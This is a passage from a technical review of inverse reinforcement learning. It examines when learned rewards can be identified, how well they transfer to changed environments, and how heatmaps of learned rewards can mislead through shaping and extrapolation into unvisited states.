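An expert that always acts optimally reveals even less, because its behaviour doesn't show *how much* worse the other actions are. In the corridor, a penalty of 100 for every step left would not change the optimal policy, but it would change the ranking of two imperfect policies if one goes left more often than the other.

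Skalse and Abate regard the ambiguity for the two randomising experts as unproblematic if the training environment doesn't change, because every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in the same order. This requires the assumed model of the expert to be correct, which they consider unrealistic for people. Even when every policy is ranked correctly, a map of the reward can show false goals.

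The guarantee no longer holds once the environment changes. When the dynamics change, it fails because of S'-redistribution. If the rewards in the slippery example are scaled up to 1,000 for success and −4,000 for a slip, a move is worth 0 on average when the probability of success is 0.8, but −50 when it falls to 0.79. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the change in the dynamics, some reward that fits the old behaviour is as far from the true reward in the new environment as their distance measure allows.

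Potential shaping alone can cause a failure when the discount factor changes. In the corridor with the false goal in cell 1, the shaping terms were made for γ = 0.9, where they cancel and the false goal is harmless. If an agent is trained with γ = 0.8 instead, they no longer cancel completely. The agent gets an extra (0.9 − 0.8) × 5 = 0.5 each time it arrives in cell 1, including each time it bumps into the wall there. Repeating this forever is worth 2.5. Even in cell 3, one step from the real goal and its reward of 1, the agent now prefers to walk to cell 1, which is worth 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.

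### Learning from several environments

A learner can rule out wrong rewards by observing experts under different dynamics. In the example with states A and B, a second expert whose two actions are swapped will choose action b, since b now leads to A. The reward for choosing action a explains the first expert's choice but not the second's, so the learner can discard it.

Rolland and colleagues turn this into a general test. They begin with how little a single expert reveals when the reward may depend on the action. Pick *any* function v of the state. The reward

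r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

then makes the expert's policy π optimal and v its value function, where λ is the weight of the entropy bonus. One could sketch an arbitrary landscape over a maze and compute a reward that makes it the correct value map. With a second expert, who has the same reward but other dynamics or another discount factor, this formula must give the same reward for both. That yields a system of linear equations with 2|S| unknowns, the two value functions. If its matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, the only freedom left is a constant.

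The test is easy to run when the transition probabilities are known. In all 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was the required 35. Rolland and colleagues also used a 100-state gridworld in which the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.2 for one expert and 0.4 for the other. They recovered an action-dependent reward up to a constant. They did the same in a single gridworld with two experts with different discount factors.

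Some rewards can't be identified with any number of experts. The agent can't affect parts of the state that change by themselves, like the weather, so adding 10 to the reward on windy days changes no decision in any environment. Rolland and colleagues built a windy gridworld with 400 states to test this. Four experts with different winds were not enough to identify the reward, and adding more did not help. The learned reward still produced the optimal policy under a new wind distribution, but a researcher who drew a separate map for each wind direction and compared their brightness could have mistaken a meaningless difference for a preference.

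Restricting the form of the reward can also resolve this ambiguity. In an investment model with 400 states, where productivity changes by itself, the behaviour of two experts was not enough to determine a general reward. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (the firm's sales, its capital stock and its investment), they recovered the weights exactly. This works only if the true reward has that form.

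These tests assume the experts' exact policies are known, but in practice a learner sees a finite number of demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how this can cause serious errors, using an example with two states where the true reward is 1 for being in state 1. In the first environment, the agent's actions don't affect the probabilities of the next state. In the second, only one action in one state affects them, shifting them by a small amount β. The rank condition for two experts holds for any β above zero. But when β is tiny, both experts act almost at random, and a reward with its sign reversed explains their behaviour nearly as well as the true one, so a heatmap of the learned reward could show state 1 as the worse state.

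Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. Each environment has its own set of shaping terms that leave behaviour unchanged, and the learner can rule out only terms that the sets don't share. If two sets almost coincide, a small error in the estimated behaviour can allow a large error in the reward. The paper measures how close the sets are by the second principal angle θ between them, which is zero when the rank condition fails. Its bound on the loss in a new environment is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), so halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large. In a gridworld with one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, stronger winds gave a larger angle, a more accurate reward and better transfer. The constants in the bound are large, and the result gives only a sufficient condition.

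Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that, if the size of the rewards is limited, a reward learned from one expert works tolerably in environments close enough to the original. Without such a limit, even a tiny change can be disastrous, as Skalse and Abate found. The slippery move lost 50 only because its rewards were in the thousands. With rewards of 1 and −4, the loss from the same change in probability would have been 0.05.

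### Choosing where to watch the expert

If some pairs of environments reveal much more than others, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration. This suits cases where the environment is easy to change but the expert's time is scarce, such as a robotics lab where objects are easy to move but every demonstration needs a skilled operator.

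The method has two phases. In the warm-up, the learner cycles through the available environments (round-robin selection) and forms a first estimate of the reward. In the active phase, it calculates how sensitive the expert's policy in each environment would be to each possible error in the estimate. An error that amounts to shaping, or that affects only unreachable states, has no effect on the policy, so demonstrations in that environment can't correct it. The learner picks the environment where the policy is most sensitive to the errors it has the least information about, observes the expert's demonstrations there, updates the estimate and repeats.

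Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the worst loss over the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are, although the length of the warm-up does. In environments outside the set, an extra loss can remain however many more demonstrations are added.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes with 49 states and 5 actions (four moves and waiting). Three goal cells had rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the learner received one demonstration per round. Choosing actively from the start, without a warm-up, took 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that round-robin selection reached with 100. The two-phase version, the only one of the two active variants with a proof, caught up only after about 60. They suspect that its warm-up is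 longer than it needs to be.

The learner often picked unsolvable mazes. If walls block all the goals but the rest of the maze is open, an expert who likes to randomise wanders evenly, so the learner can infer that the reward is constant over the reachable non-goal cells. A maze with an open path to the goal gives no such direct evidence, because the expert's route is compatible with many kinds of reward shaping along the way.

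The benefit of actively choosing environments depends on how the available environments differ. In further tests with sets of 10 random environments, Villin and colleagues measured the worst loss in 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. When the 10 were all about equally different from one another, the loss (multiplied by 100) was 2.86 for active choice, 3.15 for round-robin and 18.18 for a learner that stayed in one environment, so nearly all the benefit came from variety. When some environments were near-duplicates and others unusual, the losses were 12.63, 19.59 and 24.36, so active choice mattered more.

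The method has so far run only in small environments where the reward is a weighted sum of features, and where the dynamics, the features and the degree of randomness in the expert's choices are all known. It also needs an expert who will demonstrate on request, so it can't use most existing recordings.

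## Gridworld and maze experiments where the true reward is known

In a simulation, researchers can write down a reward, train an expert on it with ordinary RL, give the learner only recordings of the expert, and then compare the learned reward with the true one. Maps of the two rewards match almost exactly on some small problems, but on others, including plain 10 × 10 grids, the learned map is hard to read even after a program has searched for the simplest equivalent reward.

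### Random problems with sixteen states

Fu and colleagues began with randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions. They drew the transition probabilities at random, started every episode in state 1 and gave a reward of 1 for taking any action in state 0. Problems this small can be solved exactly under the randomising expert model, so the RL algorithm can't be the cause of a bad result.

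When the reward term g took only the state as input, AIRL's reward map matched the true one, with a single dark state. When g also took the action as input, AIRL returned what the AIRL paper calls a shaped advantage function.

Their proof that g equals the true reward assumes deterministic moves, which these problems lack. The test that Rolland and colleagues restate, which compares the actions with each other, explains the match better. If the transition probabilities for all four actions are random numbers, almost certainly no function of the state, other than a constant, has the same expected next value under every action. The expert's behaviour therefore fixes a state-only reward up to a constant, and plotting both maps with the same mean removes that constant. This makes random problems about the easiest case. In a maze, the actions lead only to neighbouring cells, and some mazes fail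 the test.

The state-action result is harder to read because an advantage compares actions within a single state. All four actions in state 0 earn the same reward of 1, so their advantages don't mark state 0 as the goal. The reward instead raises the advantages of actions one step earlier that tend to lead to state 0. If one action in state 7 leads there with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.05, and they are otherwise equally good, the first has the higher advantage. The map therefore shows favoured moves scattered over all 16 states.

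Fu and colleagues then sampled a new transition table and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The policy from the state-only reward performed optimally, while the one from the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing at random. This makes sense because the favoured action in state 7 now leads somewhere else.

### A maze whose wall moves

In Fu and colleagues' next experiment, a point mass must reach a goal in a small two-dimensional maze. The only way round a wall is on the left during training, but on the right in the test maze. They learned a reward in the first maze and trained a new policy on it in the second. They did the same with a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which learned to run forwards. For the test, they shrank and disabled two of its front legs.

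The table gives the mean true score over five runs, and higher is better. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. GAIL has no reward to retrain on, so its row shows the old policy in the new environment.

| Source of the policy | Input to the reward | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
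| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL | state | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy copied | none | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | none | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL scores within 0.4 points of an agent trained on the true reward. The state-action version does slightly worse than the policy GAIL copies from the expert, because it rewards the agent for taking the old path, which the wall now blocks.

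A state-only form does not guarantee a good reward, as GAN-GCL's result of −41.8 shows. According to Fu and colleagues, that method learned poor rewards even for the original task. Its state-only reward has one number per position and could easily be drawn as a heatmap, so being able to map a reward is not evidence of its quality.

The ant's result is more mixed. With AIRL's state-only reward, it learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs, but it scored only 41% as much as an ant trained on the true reward. The gap could come from errors in the learned reward or from that reward being harder to train on. A heatmap can't show which, because the ant's state has too many variables to plot.

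Fu and colleagues printed a map of the learned reward in the maze, but no map of the true reward beside it. They attribute the good transfer to the lack of shaping they see in the learned reward map.

Without the star that marks the goal, a reader of this map could still guess that the goal is in the region with the highest reward, and in this maze they would probably be right. They could not confirm that there is little shaping, though. A slope around the bright spot would be shaping if the designer meant to reward only arrival, but part of the task if the designer meant to reward closeness to the target everywhere. The reader also couldn't predict the route, since a reward for positions contains no information about walls. Nor could they tell from the map that the reward still works after the wall moves; the evidence for that is the score of −8.82.

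A map of the state-action reward would have been easier to misread. That reward encourages the old path, so averaging it over actions might well produce a bright trail around the left side of the wall. A reader couldn't tell from the trail alone whether it showed the expert's habit or the expert's goal, because some tasks do reward a particular path. One of them appears in the preprocessing experiments below.

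### Rewards read out of a Q-function

AIRL trains a policy and a reward against each other, and methods of this kind are often unstable. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, train a single Q-network instead and calculate everything else from it. The policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). The soft value of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions, and the reward for a transition is

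r(s, a, s') = Q(s, a) − γV(s').

If Q is 4.6, the value of the next state is 5 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 4.6 − 4.5 = 0.1. Overestimating the next state's value by 4%, as 5.2, would change the reward to −0.08. Because the reward is a small difference between large numbers, a Q-network can be accurate enough to act well and still give a poor reward map.

Shaping is also very easy to introduce. Adding 3 to the Q-value of every action in one cell doesn't change the policy, which depends only on the differences between the actions' Q-values. But it also raises the cell's value by 3, so the reward for leaving the cell rises by 3 and the reward for entering it falls by 2.7. This is potential shaping with a potential of −3 in that cell.

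Since the policy doesn't determine these levels, another part of the training objective must. Garg and colleagues use several penalties, one of which keeps the squared reward small on the expert's transitions. They show that, with the standard form of this penalty, the optimal reward is 2(1 − ρ/ρ_E), where ρ and ρ_E are the shares of time that the learner and the expert spend on a given state and action. If the expert's share is 3% and the learner's is 2%, the reward is about 0.67. If the learner's share is 6%, it is −2, and if the shares are equal, it is 0. So a map of this reward shows where the expert goes more often than the learned policy. Some difference remains after training because the objective also includes a bonus for randomising, which keeps the learner from copying the expert exactly.

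One of Garg and colleagues' three sets of pictures shows the reward learned from 30 demonstrations in a gridworld where the agent starts in a random cell and can move in four directions or stay. Another compares their method, IQ-Learn, with classical maximum-entropy IRL on a small grid. The two methods gave very similar rewards, and IQ-Learn was more than three times as fast. This is good evidence that IQ-Learn works, but weaker evidence that either reward is right, since both methods model the expert in the same way and could share an error.

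The third picture comes from a variant that learns a state-only reward, in a point-mass maze with a barrier on the right. Garg and colleagues point out that the reward is high on all sides of the goal and take this as a sign that it doesn't depend on the action. The check is sensible, because a reward for copying the expert's route should be brighter on the side from which the expert arrives. But the picture could still show value rather than reward, since value also falls off in every direction in open space. Comparing spots on either side of the barrier would be a better test. Value depends on the length of the path to the goal, so a map of value would be darker close behind the barrier than at a spot on the open side that is equally near the goal in a straight line.

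The most often cited result for these rewards is a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. This correlation compares totals for whole *episodes*, not the rewards of single states, so two rewards can match on it and still produce very different maps. For example, if one reward gives 0, 0, 0 and 1 over the four steps to a goal and another gives 0.25 at each step, every such walk has the same total under both. Shaping also mostly cancels over an episode when there is little discounting.

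Other results show that it is easy to score well on this measure. On Hopper, the reward from GAIL reached 0.90, although a fully trained GAIL discriminator gives every transition the same score. SQIL, which assigns 1 to the expert's transitions and 0 to the learner's, reached 0.72. IQ-Learn also scored 0.99 on CartPole, where the true reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls. Any constant positive reward would score a perfect 1 there, because its total depends only on the length of the episode. The correlations for the other tasks were 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on the video game Pong.

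Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so the rewards cannot simply be reused if the environment changes. They suggest training a separate reward model on the Q-network's output as a possible next step.

### Searching for the simplest equivalent map

One can also try to fix the map after the reward is learned. Potential shaping never changes the optimal policy, so a program can search through all shaped versions of a learned reward and plot the most readable one. Jenner and Gleave call this reward preprocessing. They look for the potential Φ that gives the shaped reward the lowest cost J.

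On grids, Φ is a table with one number per cell. For larger tasks, it is usually a small neural network. The program adjusts Φ by gradient descent and only needs to evaluate the original reward, so it doesn't matter how that reward works inside or how it was trained.

There are two kinds of cost, because a reward can be easy to read in more than one way. A *sparse* reward is close to zero almost everywhere, so the reader only has to look at a few transitions. Its cost is

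J_sparse(r) = E[f(r(s, a, s'))].

A *smooth* reward changes little from one step to the next, so the reader can follow the trend. Its cost compares consecutive transitions:

J_smooth(r) = E[f(r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₂))].

In both formulas, f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|), and E is an average over transitions. On the grids, this average gives all possible transitions equal weight. The sequences 0, 0, 3, 3 and 0, 3, 0, 3 are equally sparse, but the first is smoother because its changes add up to 3 rather than 9. Jenner and Gleave suggest showing users the best version under each cost and letting them choose, but users may pick the picture that agrees with what they expected.

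The sparsity cost can be calculated for the four-cell corridor, although their paper does not do this. With f(x) = |x|, the version with a false goal in cell 1 has a cost of 11/6 (about 1.83), and the true reward has a cost of 1/6 (about 0.17). The search would remove the false goal, but it would not stop at the true reward, because the version shaped with the optimal values V* has a cost of only 0.07, the lowest any potential can reach here. That version gives 0 for every step right and small penalties for moving left, so the search would replace a perfectly readable reward with one that hides the goal.

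This happens because the cost measures the total size of the rewards, not how many are nonzero, and three small penalties add up to less than one reward of 1. A longer corridor has more wrong moves to penalise, so with nine or more cells the version shaped with V* has a higher cost than the true reward. A 10 × 10 grid has far more wrong moves, so the problem should be much less serious there.

Jenner and Gleave tested the method on two such grids. The *Goal* reward is 1 on a single square in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. The *Path* reward encourages the agent to follow a diagonal path to the goal. They disguised each reward with three potentials: the Manhattan distance from the goal (the number of horizontal and vertical steps), the negative of that distance, and random numbers.

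The first disguise is especially misleading. With γ = 0.9, from a distance of 4, a step away from the goal gains 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5, while a step towards it loses 4 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.3. Near the goal, the map seems to show a reward for moving away, although the best policy is still to go straight to the goal.

Preprocessing brought all three disguised versions of the Goal reward back close to the original and left the undisguised version largely unchanged. It also recovered something similar to the Path reward, which is more impressive because that reward isn't sparse. The choice of f made very little difference.

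These tests favor the method, however, because each disguised reward differs from a simple one only by a potential. The simple reward is therefore always among the candidates, and the cost function only has to select it.

### Why the learned rewards stayed messy

The method did much worse on learned rewards. Jenner and Gleave trained AIRL on demonstrations from an expert policy in both grids. They also trained reward models on preferences, using a program that judged which of two pieces of behaviour was better according to the true reward. After preprocessing, the preference-learned rewards still looked very noisy, although the goal tended to be somewhat easier to see. The AIRL rewards were even further from the true reward, and no potential could remove the difference.

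This need not contradict AIRL's success on the 16-state problems, because the map that succeeded there was state-only, while the reward models on these grids had a separate number for every transition. Such a model should end up with a shaped reward, as Fu and colleagues found.

That should not have been an obstacle, though. If the expert fits the randomising model and moves are deterministic, the soft advantage is exactly the true reward shaped with the soft value function, and preprocessing is designed to remove shaping. So if AIRL had reached its theoretical optimum, the true reward would have been among the candidates, as in the hand-made tests. The failure suggests that training did not reach that optimum. Perhaps some transitions were too rare in the data, the expert didn't randomise as the theory assumes, or the adversarial training had not converged. The experiment doesn't distinguish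 between these explanations. Jenner and Gleave conclude that neither method's learned reward was just the true reward with complicated but valid shaping.

Noise is hard to remove because a potential on the 10 × 10 grid has only 100 adjustable numbers, while there are up to 500 rewards. If the errors on different transitions are independent, the best-fitting potential can cancel about a fifth of their variance.

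What remains after preprocessing can change what an agent does. Suppose staying at the goal is worth 1 per step, but an error makes staying in some other cell worth 1.2. An agent trained on this reward would do better to stop in that cell than to walk on to the goal. Adding a potential, by contrast, changes the map's colours without changing which behaviour the agent prefers. A map that still looks messy after preprocessing may therefore accurately show a bad reward.

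Results from mountain car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, support this reading. Jenner and Gleave again learned rewards from simulated preferences. In one version the simulated judge used the true reward, and in another the true reward shaped with the optimal value function, to imitate people who give credit for partial progress. Preprocessing made both learned rewards much simpler, especially the second, but noise remained. As a control, they preprocessed versions of the true reward that they had shaped by hand. For two simple potentials this recovered the true reward exactly, apart from a constant, and for a more complex one it gave a much simpler curve. Since preprocessing could produce clean curves when the input had no errors, the remaining noise probably came from the learned rewards.

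Jenner and Gleave see two problems with their choice of which rewards count as equivalent. One is that the class includes too many rewards. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy easier or harder for an RL algorithm to find, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the version shown in the map. This matters when using the map to predict an agent's behaviour, especially in tasks where good policies are hard to find.

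The class is too small in another way, because it excludes S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action and is also harmless if the dynamics never change. Allowing it could remove more of the noise from the map, but might also hide an error that would matter under new dynamics.

The 2025 survey of reward models by Yu, Wan and colleagues still presents preprocessing as the way to make a reward interpretable. That is fair for rewards that differ from a simple one only by shaping, but it seems to overstate how well preprocessing works on learned rewards, given the results of the grid experiments.

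### Maps for several agents

MA-UITD, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, learns one reward per agent from a fixed set of recordings. For each action in the data, it estimates which features of the world the agent can expect to encounter later, averaging over what the other agents tend to do. It then weights these features so that the actions the agent took score higher than the alternatives. Applying the same weights to the features of a single state gives the reward for arriving there.

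Zhang and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks with known rewards. Simple Spread is the earlier task with two agents and two landmarks. In Simple Push, a "good" agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary pushes it away. In Gems, a red and a blue agent can each collect gems of their own colour for a reward of 1. They can also collect a purple gem together for a reward of 6, which ends the episode.

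The table compares MA-UITD with two older methods: MA-AIRL, which extends AIRL to several agents, and MAMQL, which learns Q-functions. Each entry gives the true return of the learned policy and, after the slash, the correlation between the learned and true rewards. Unlike the Hopper figure, these correlations are for single transitions, taken from 500 test episodes not used for training. All the results are for the versions with discrete actions.

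| Method | Simple Spread | Simple Push, good agent | Gems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −21.6 | −7.23 | 3.58 |
| MA-AIRL | −22.1 / 0.64 | −7.89 / 0.58 | 0.52 / 0.23 |
| MAMQL | −28.1 / −0.14 | −7.44 / 0.00 | 2.59 / 0.14 |
| MA-UITD | −21.8 / 0.94 | −7.32 / 0.85 | 2.95 / 0.71 |

MAMQL's good agent in Simple Push played almost as well as the expert, yet its learned reward had no correlation with the true one. Good behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate reward map. The reward may still have been useful, because harmless shaping also lowers a correlation computed over single transitions. The policies were learned together with the rewards, so their returns don't show how a new agent would perform if trained on the reward alone.

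The differences between the methods are easier to understand in the maps for Simple Spread, which vary the position of agent 1. In MA-UITD's maps, when one agent is close to a landmark, the other landmark becomes more rewarding for its partner, as it should. The maps for the two agents are also nearly identical, which is correct because the agents share one reward. MA-AIRL's maps have sharp peaks around individual landmarks, even though its policy scored almost as well as the expert. MAMQL's maps show high rewards in the wrong places and differ markedly between the two agents.

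The Gems maps vary the red agent's position while the blue agent waits at the purple gem. Each map has its own colour scale, centred on zero. This makes it easy to see a peak in the wrong place, a reward with the wrong sign or the wrong balance between gems. In the true map, a private gem should be one sixth as strong as the purple one. If a method learned 3 and 6 instead of 1 and 6, the private gem would be visibly too bright.

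Separate scales hide the overall size of a reward, and the correlation ignores it too. A method that learned 0.01 for a private gem and 0.06 for the purple one would get exactly the right picture and a correlation of 1, so neither would reveal the error.

A constant added to every reward is visible in principle but easy to overlook. If a method added 0.5 in Gems, the purple gem would be worth 6.5 and the background would be tinted at only about 8% of full strength. But an agent that avoided the purple gem for all 80 steps could collect 40 from the background, so avoiding the gem would become better than collecting it.

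This slice can also hide an error. A network that had learned to value the purple gem regardless of where the blue agent was would produce the same bright spot, and only a second map with the blue agent somewhere else would reveal the mistake.

For the version of Simple Spread with continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues vary agent 2 instead and again give each map its own scale, this time without centring it on zero. Adding a constant to every reward therefore leaves the map unchanged. The correlation for this version was 0.83, but the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the rewards, was 0.39. They suggest that many transitions have similar rewards, so small errors can swap their order. Large contrasts between regions of a map are therefore more trustworthy than small differences between neighbouring positions.

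Zhang and colleagues also plot the true and learned rewards against distances, such as the distance from an agent to a gem, without rescaling the learned values. These curves can show errors of scale and added constants that are not visible in the maps. The curves use only transitions from the test episodes, whereas the maps cover the whole arena, including any positions no agent visited.

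## Reward values in states the demonstrations do not cover

A trained reward network returns a number for any input, so a heatmap can colour cells that no agent entered during training. Those colours come from the network's starting weights or from extrapolation, but they look the same as the colours of visited cells. Shaping is a separate problem that can distort a map even when the demonstrations cover every cell.

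### What training can and cannot change

Maximum-entropy IRL, the family that includes AIRL, looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable under the randomising expert model. Fu and colleagues derive the direction in which each training step moves the network's parameters θ:

E_expert[Σ ∂r(s, a)/∂θ] − E_learner[Σ ∂r(s, a)/∂θ]

The sums run over the steps of an episode. The first average is over the demonstrations, and the second is over the behaviour the current reward would produce. Training raises the reward in states the expert visits more often than the learner and lowers it in states the learner visits more often.

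For a table with one reward per cell, the formula reduces to the expert's visits per episode minus the learner's. If the expert enters a cell 0.5 times per episode and the learner 2 times, the difference is −1.5, and a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the entry by 0.15. If neither enters it, the difference is 0 and the entry keeps its starting value. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, 2015) replaced the table with a neural network and backpropagated the same difference in visits through it as the error signal.

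Their method calculates the learner's visits from the transition probabilities. A randomising learner has some chance of entering every cell it can reach, so each training step slightly lowers the reward of any reachable cell that is missing from the demonstrations. These reductions shrink as the learner visits the cell less, so the cell darkens more and more slowly, and its final colour depends partly on when training stopped. The dark colour may also mean very little, because training treats the expert's visit rate for a missing cell as zero. If the expert enters a cell in 2% of episodes, four demonstrations will all miss it 92% of the time.

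AIRL instead estimates the learner's visits from recorded trajectories, so even a reachable cell can be missing from both the demonstrations and the learner's trajectories. If the reward function is a neural network, that cell's reward can still change because all cells share the same weights.

For example, a corridor has five cells at x = 0 to 4, all with y = 0, and a room lies above it at y = 3, behind a door that stays locked during training. The reward network is reduced to r = ax + by + c, with random starting values for a, b and c. Suppose training ends with a = 0.5 and c = −1, so the reward rises from −1 at the left end of the corridor to 1 at the right. Every recorded state has y = 0, so the gradient for b is always zero and b keeps its starting value. If b started at 0.5, the right end of the room gets a reward of 2.5 and is the brightest place on the map. If b started at −0.5, the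 same cell gets −0.5, even though the demonstrations and the corridor rewards are the same in both runs.

The network continues the corridor's left-to-right slope into the room, so the values there look learned, whereas a table with random starting values would give the room a speckled pattern that looks like noise.

If the door were open, training could correct the bright room. The learner would enter for the high reward, and each visit that the expert didn't match would lower b. A falsely dark room is more likely to go uncorrected, because its low reward discourages the learner from entering. The locked bright room causes trouble only when someone opens the door and trains a new agent on the reward.

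### Four demonstrations of one goal

In a task from *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a point must move to the centre of a square. There are four five-step demonstrations, one from each corner. Maximum-entropy methods learned a reward that is high along these four paths and low elsewhere, so the reward map shows a bright X. For AIRL, the map plots g, without the shaping network.

Their own method, BC-IRL, produced a smooth bowl whose reward rises towards the centre from every side. It judges a reward by the policy that results from it:

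1. Update the policy using the current reward.
2. In the demonstrated states, measure the squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's.
3. Trace this error back through the policy update and adjust the reward to reduce it.

The policy update uses rewards from all the states the learner explored, so step 3 also adjusts rewards in states off the demonstrated paths. It can't directly adjust the reward of a state the learner never entered.

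To test the maps, Szot and colleagues trained new policies from starting points that did not overlap with the original ones. After 5 million steps, the average squared distance to the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward, 0.53 with AIRL's and 0.36 with an exact version of maximum-entropy IRL. The last two averages are uncertain because the results varied widely across three seeds. The paper reports standard errors of 0.78 and 0.62 for them, but the standard error of non-negative values can't exceed their mean. If these figures are standard deviations across the seeds, they are consistent with two runs that ended near the goal and one that ended far from it.

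The dark areas between the arms of the X weren't a lasting obstacle either. After 15 million steps, the policy trained on AIRL's reward came within a squared distance of 0.08 of the goal, because all the demonstrations end there and the X is bright at that point. The map placed the goal almost correctly but gave an agent starting off the X little guidance on how to reach it.

The bowl is the better training signal, but it may not be part of what the expert wanted, just as a slope around the goal may not be in the maze with the moving wall. BC-IRL's objective measures how well the policy matches the expert after one more update, so it probably favours a slope that helps training, whether or not the true reward has one.

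Adding an obstacle removed most of BC-IRL's advantage. From new starting points, its reward then led to a squared distance of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for exact maximum-entropy IRL and 1.42 for AIRL.

### Robot arms and wider goals

The clearest results come from a simulated Fetch robot arm, which must bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube with 20 cm sides. Szot and colleagues then drew goals from larger cubes and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The table compares their success rates with those of GAIL's copied policy. The second column gives the share of each test cube's volume inside the training cube.

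| Side of test cube | Inside training cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | GAIL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 51% | 100% | 96% | 88% |
| 40 cm | 12.5% | 100% | 94% | 58% |
| 55 cm | 5% | 76% | 34% | 37% |

AIRL's reward still worked well in the 40 cm cube, where seven eighths of the volume was new, so extrapolated rewards aren't always wrong. It stopped working well somewhere between 40 and 55 cm, where training on it became no better than copying GAIL's policy. When the test excluded the training region, BC-IRL succeeded 78% of the time at 55 cm and AIRL succeeded 34% of the time.

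Coverage depends more on where the demonstrations are than on how many there are. Adding demonstrations from the same region didn't help AIRL, whose success rate in the largest cube was 42% with 5 demonstrations and 38% with 100.

In the other robot task, TriFinger, three fingers must each reach a target, and the reward is learned from a single demonstration. Szot and colleagues measure error as distance for this task rather than reporting success rates. With the most varied starting positions, the error was 0.0061 for BC-IRL and 0.0117 for AIRL. AIRL was already less accurate in the original setting, with an error of 0.007 compared with 0.002 for BC-IRL, so this test is weaker evidence about extrapolation.

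### Paths the expert took but the learner missed

A learned reward can be poor even in states the demonstrations cover. In *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021) built a task where a walker takes five steps, going up or down at each one. All 32 paths are equally good, and the 8,000 demonstrations cover them all. The learner's policy is a mixture of only 10 components, so it tends to miss some paths.

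G-EIM adapts AIRL's discriminator to whole paths. V-IRL trains a series of discriminators, each of which estimates how the current reward should change, and adds up their estimates. Over five trials, each method's learned reward at the centres of the 32 paths was compared with its reward at 100 random points. V-IRL gave high rewards to the good paths whether or not the learner had explored them. G-EIM clearly favoured the explored paths and represented the others only roughly. A new policy with 25 components, trained on V-IRL's reward, found paths that the original learner had missed.

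G-EIM struggles because it keeps the form of AIRL's discriminator, which here is exp(R) / (exp(R) + q), where R is the reward and q is the learner's probability density for the whole path. Suppose exp(R) is 0.01, which is too low, and q is 0.000001 because the learner almost never takes that path. The output is then 0.9999. The discriminator already classifies the path as the expert's, so training barely raises R. Freymuth and colleagues similarly suggest that G-EIM struggles because its training gives less weight to demonstrations the learner hasn't explored.

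One remedy is to mix the learner's own samples with samples that resemble the demonstrations. Fu and colleagues' derivation uses an even mixture of the policy and a rough density estimate of the expert's actions, and Freymuth and colleagues draw half their samples from a smoothed copy of the demonstrations. Neither method would help with the locked room, because the expert never went there.

### Filling the gaps on purpose

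In some methods, the designer decides how the reward should behave away from the demonstrations. *SR-Reward* (2025) warns that neural networks can greatly overestimate values in unfamiliar states, and trains its reward to fall with distance from the demonstrations. This is sensible for an agent that should stay close to the demonstrated states. But a reader could easily mistake the resulting dark regions for places the expert avoided, when they come from the designer's caution.

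Another option is to collect failures. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with *trap states*, from which the agent can never reach the goal. Successful demonstrations don't contain them. The method records the agent's failed attempts as it practises, then trains the reward on labels that go from near 0 at the start of a run to near 1 at the end of a successful run or near −1 at the end of a failed one. This provides real data about states the demonstrations don't cover. However, the method treats the last state of every failed run as a trap, so if the agent runs out of time in a harmless corridor, the reward heatmap will be darker there.

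### Showing where the data end

The simplest safeguard is to mask or fade cells with few visits. Marking the expert's and the learner's visits separately also helps, since G-EIM's failures occurred where only the expert had been. Grey hatching is safer than fading to white, because white means low reward on many colour scales. If the heatmap shows a slice of a larger state space, the counts should include only visits where the variables not plotted were near their fixed values. A car may have crossed a parking bay a hundred times at 30 km/h without ever stopping there, so the bay should still be hatched in the slice at zero speed.

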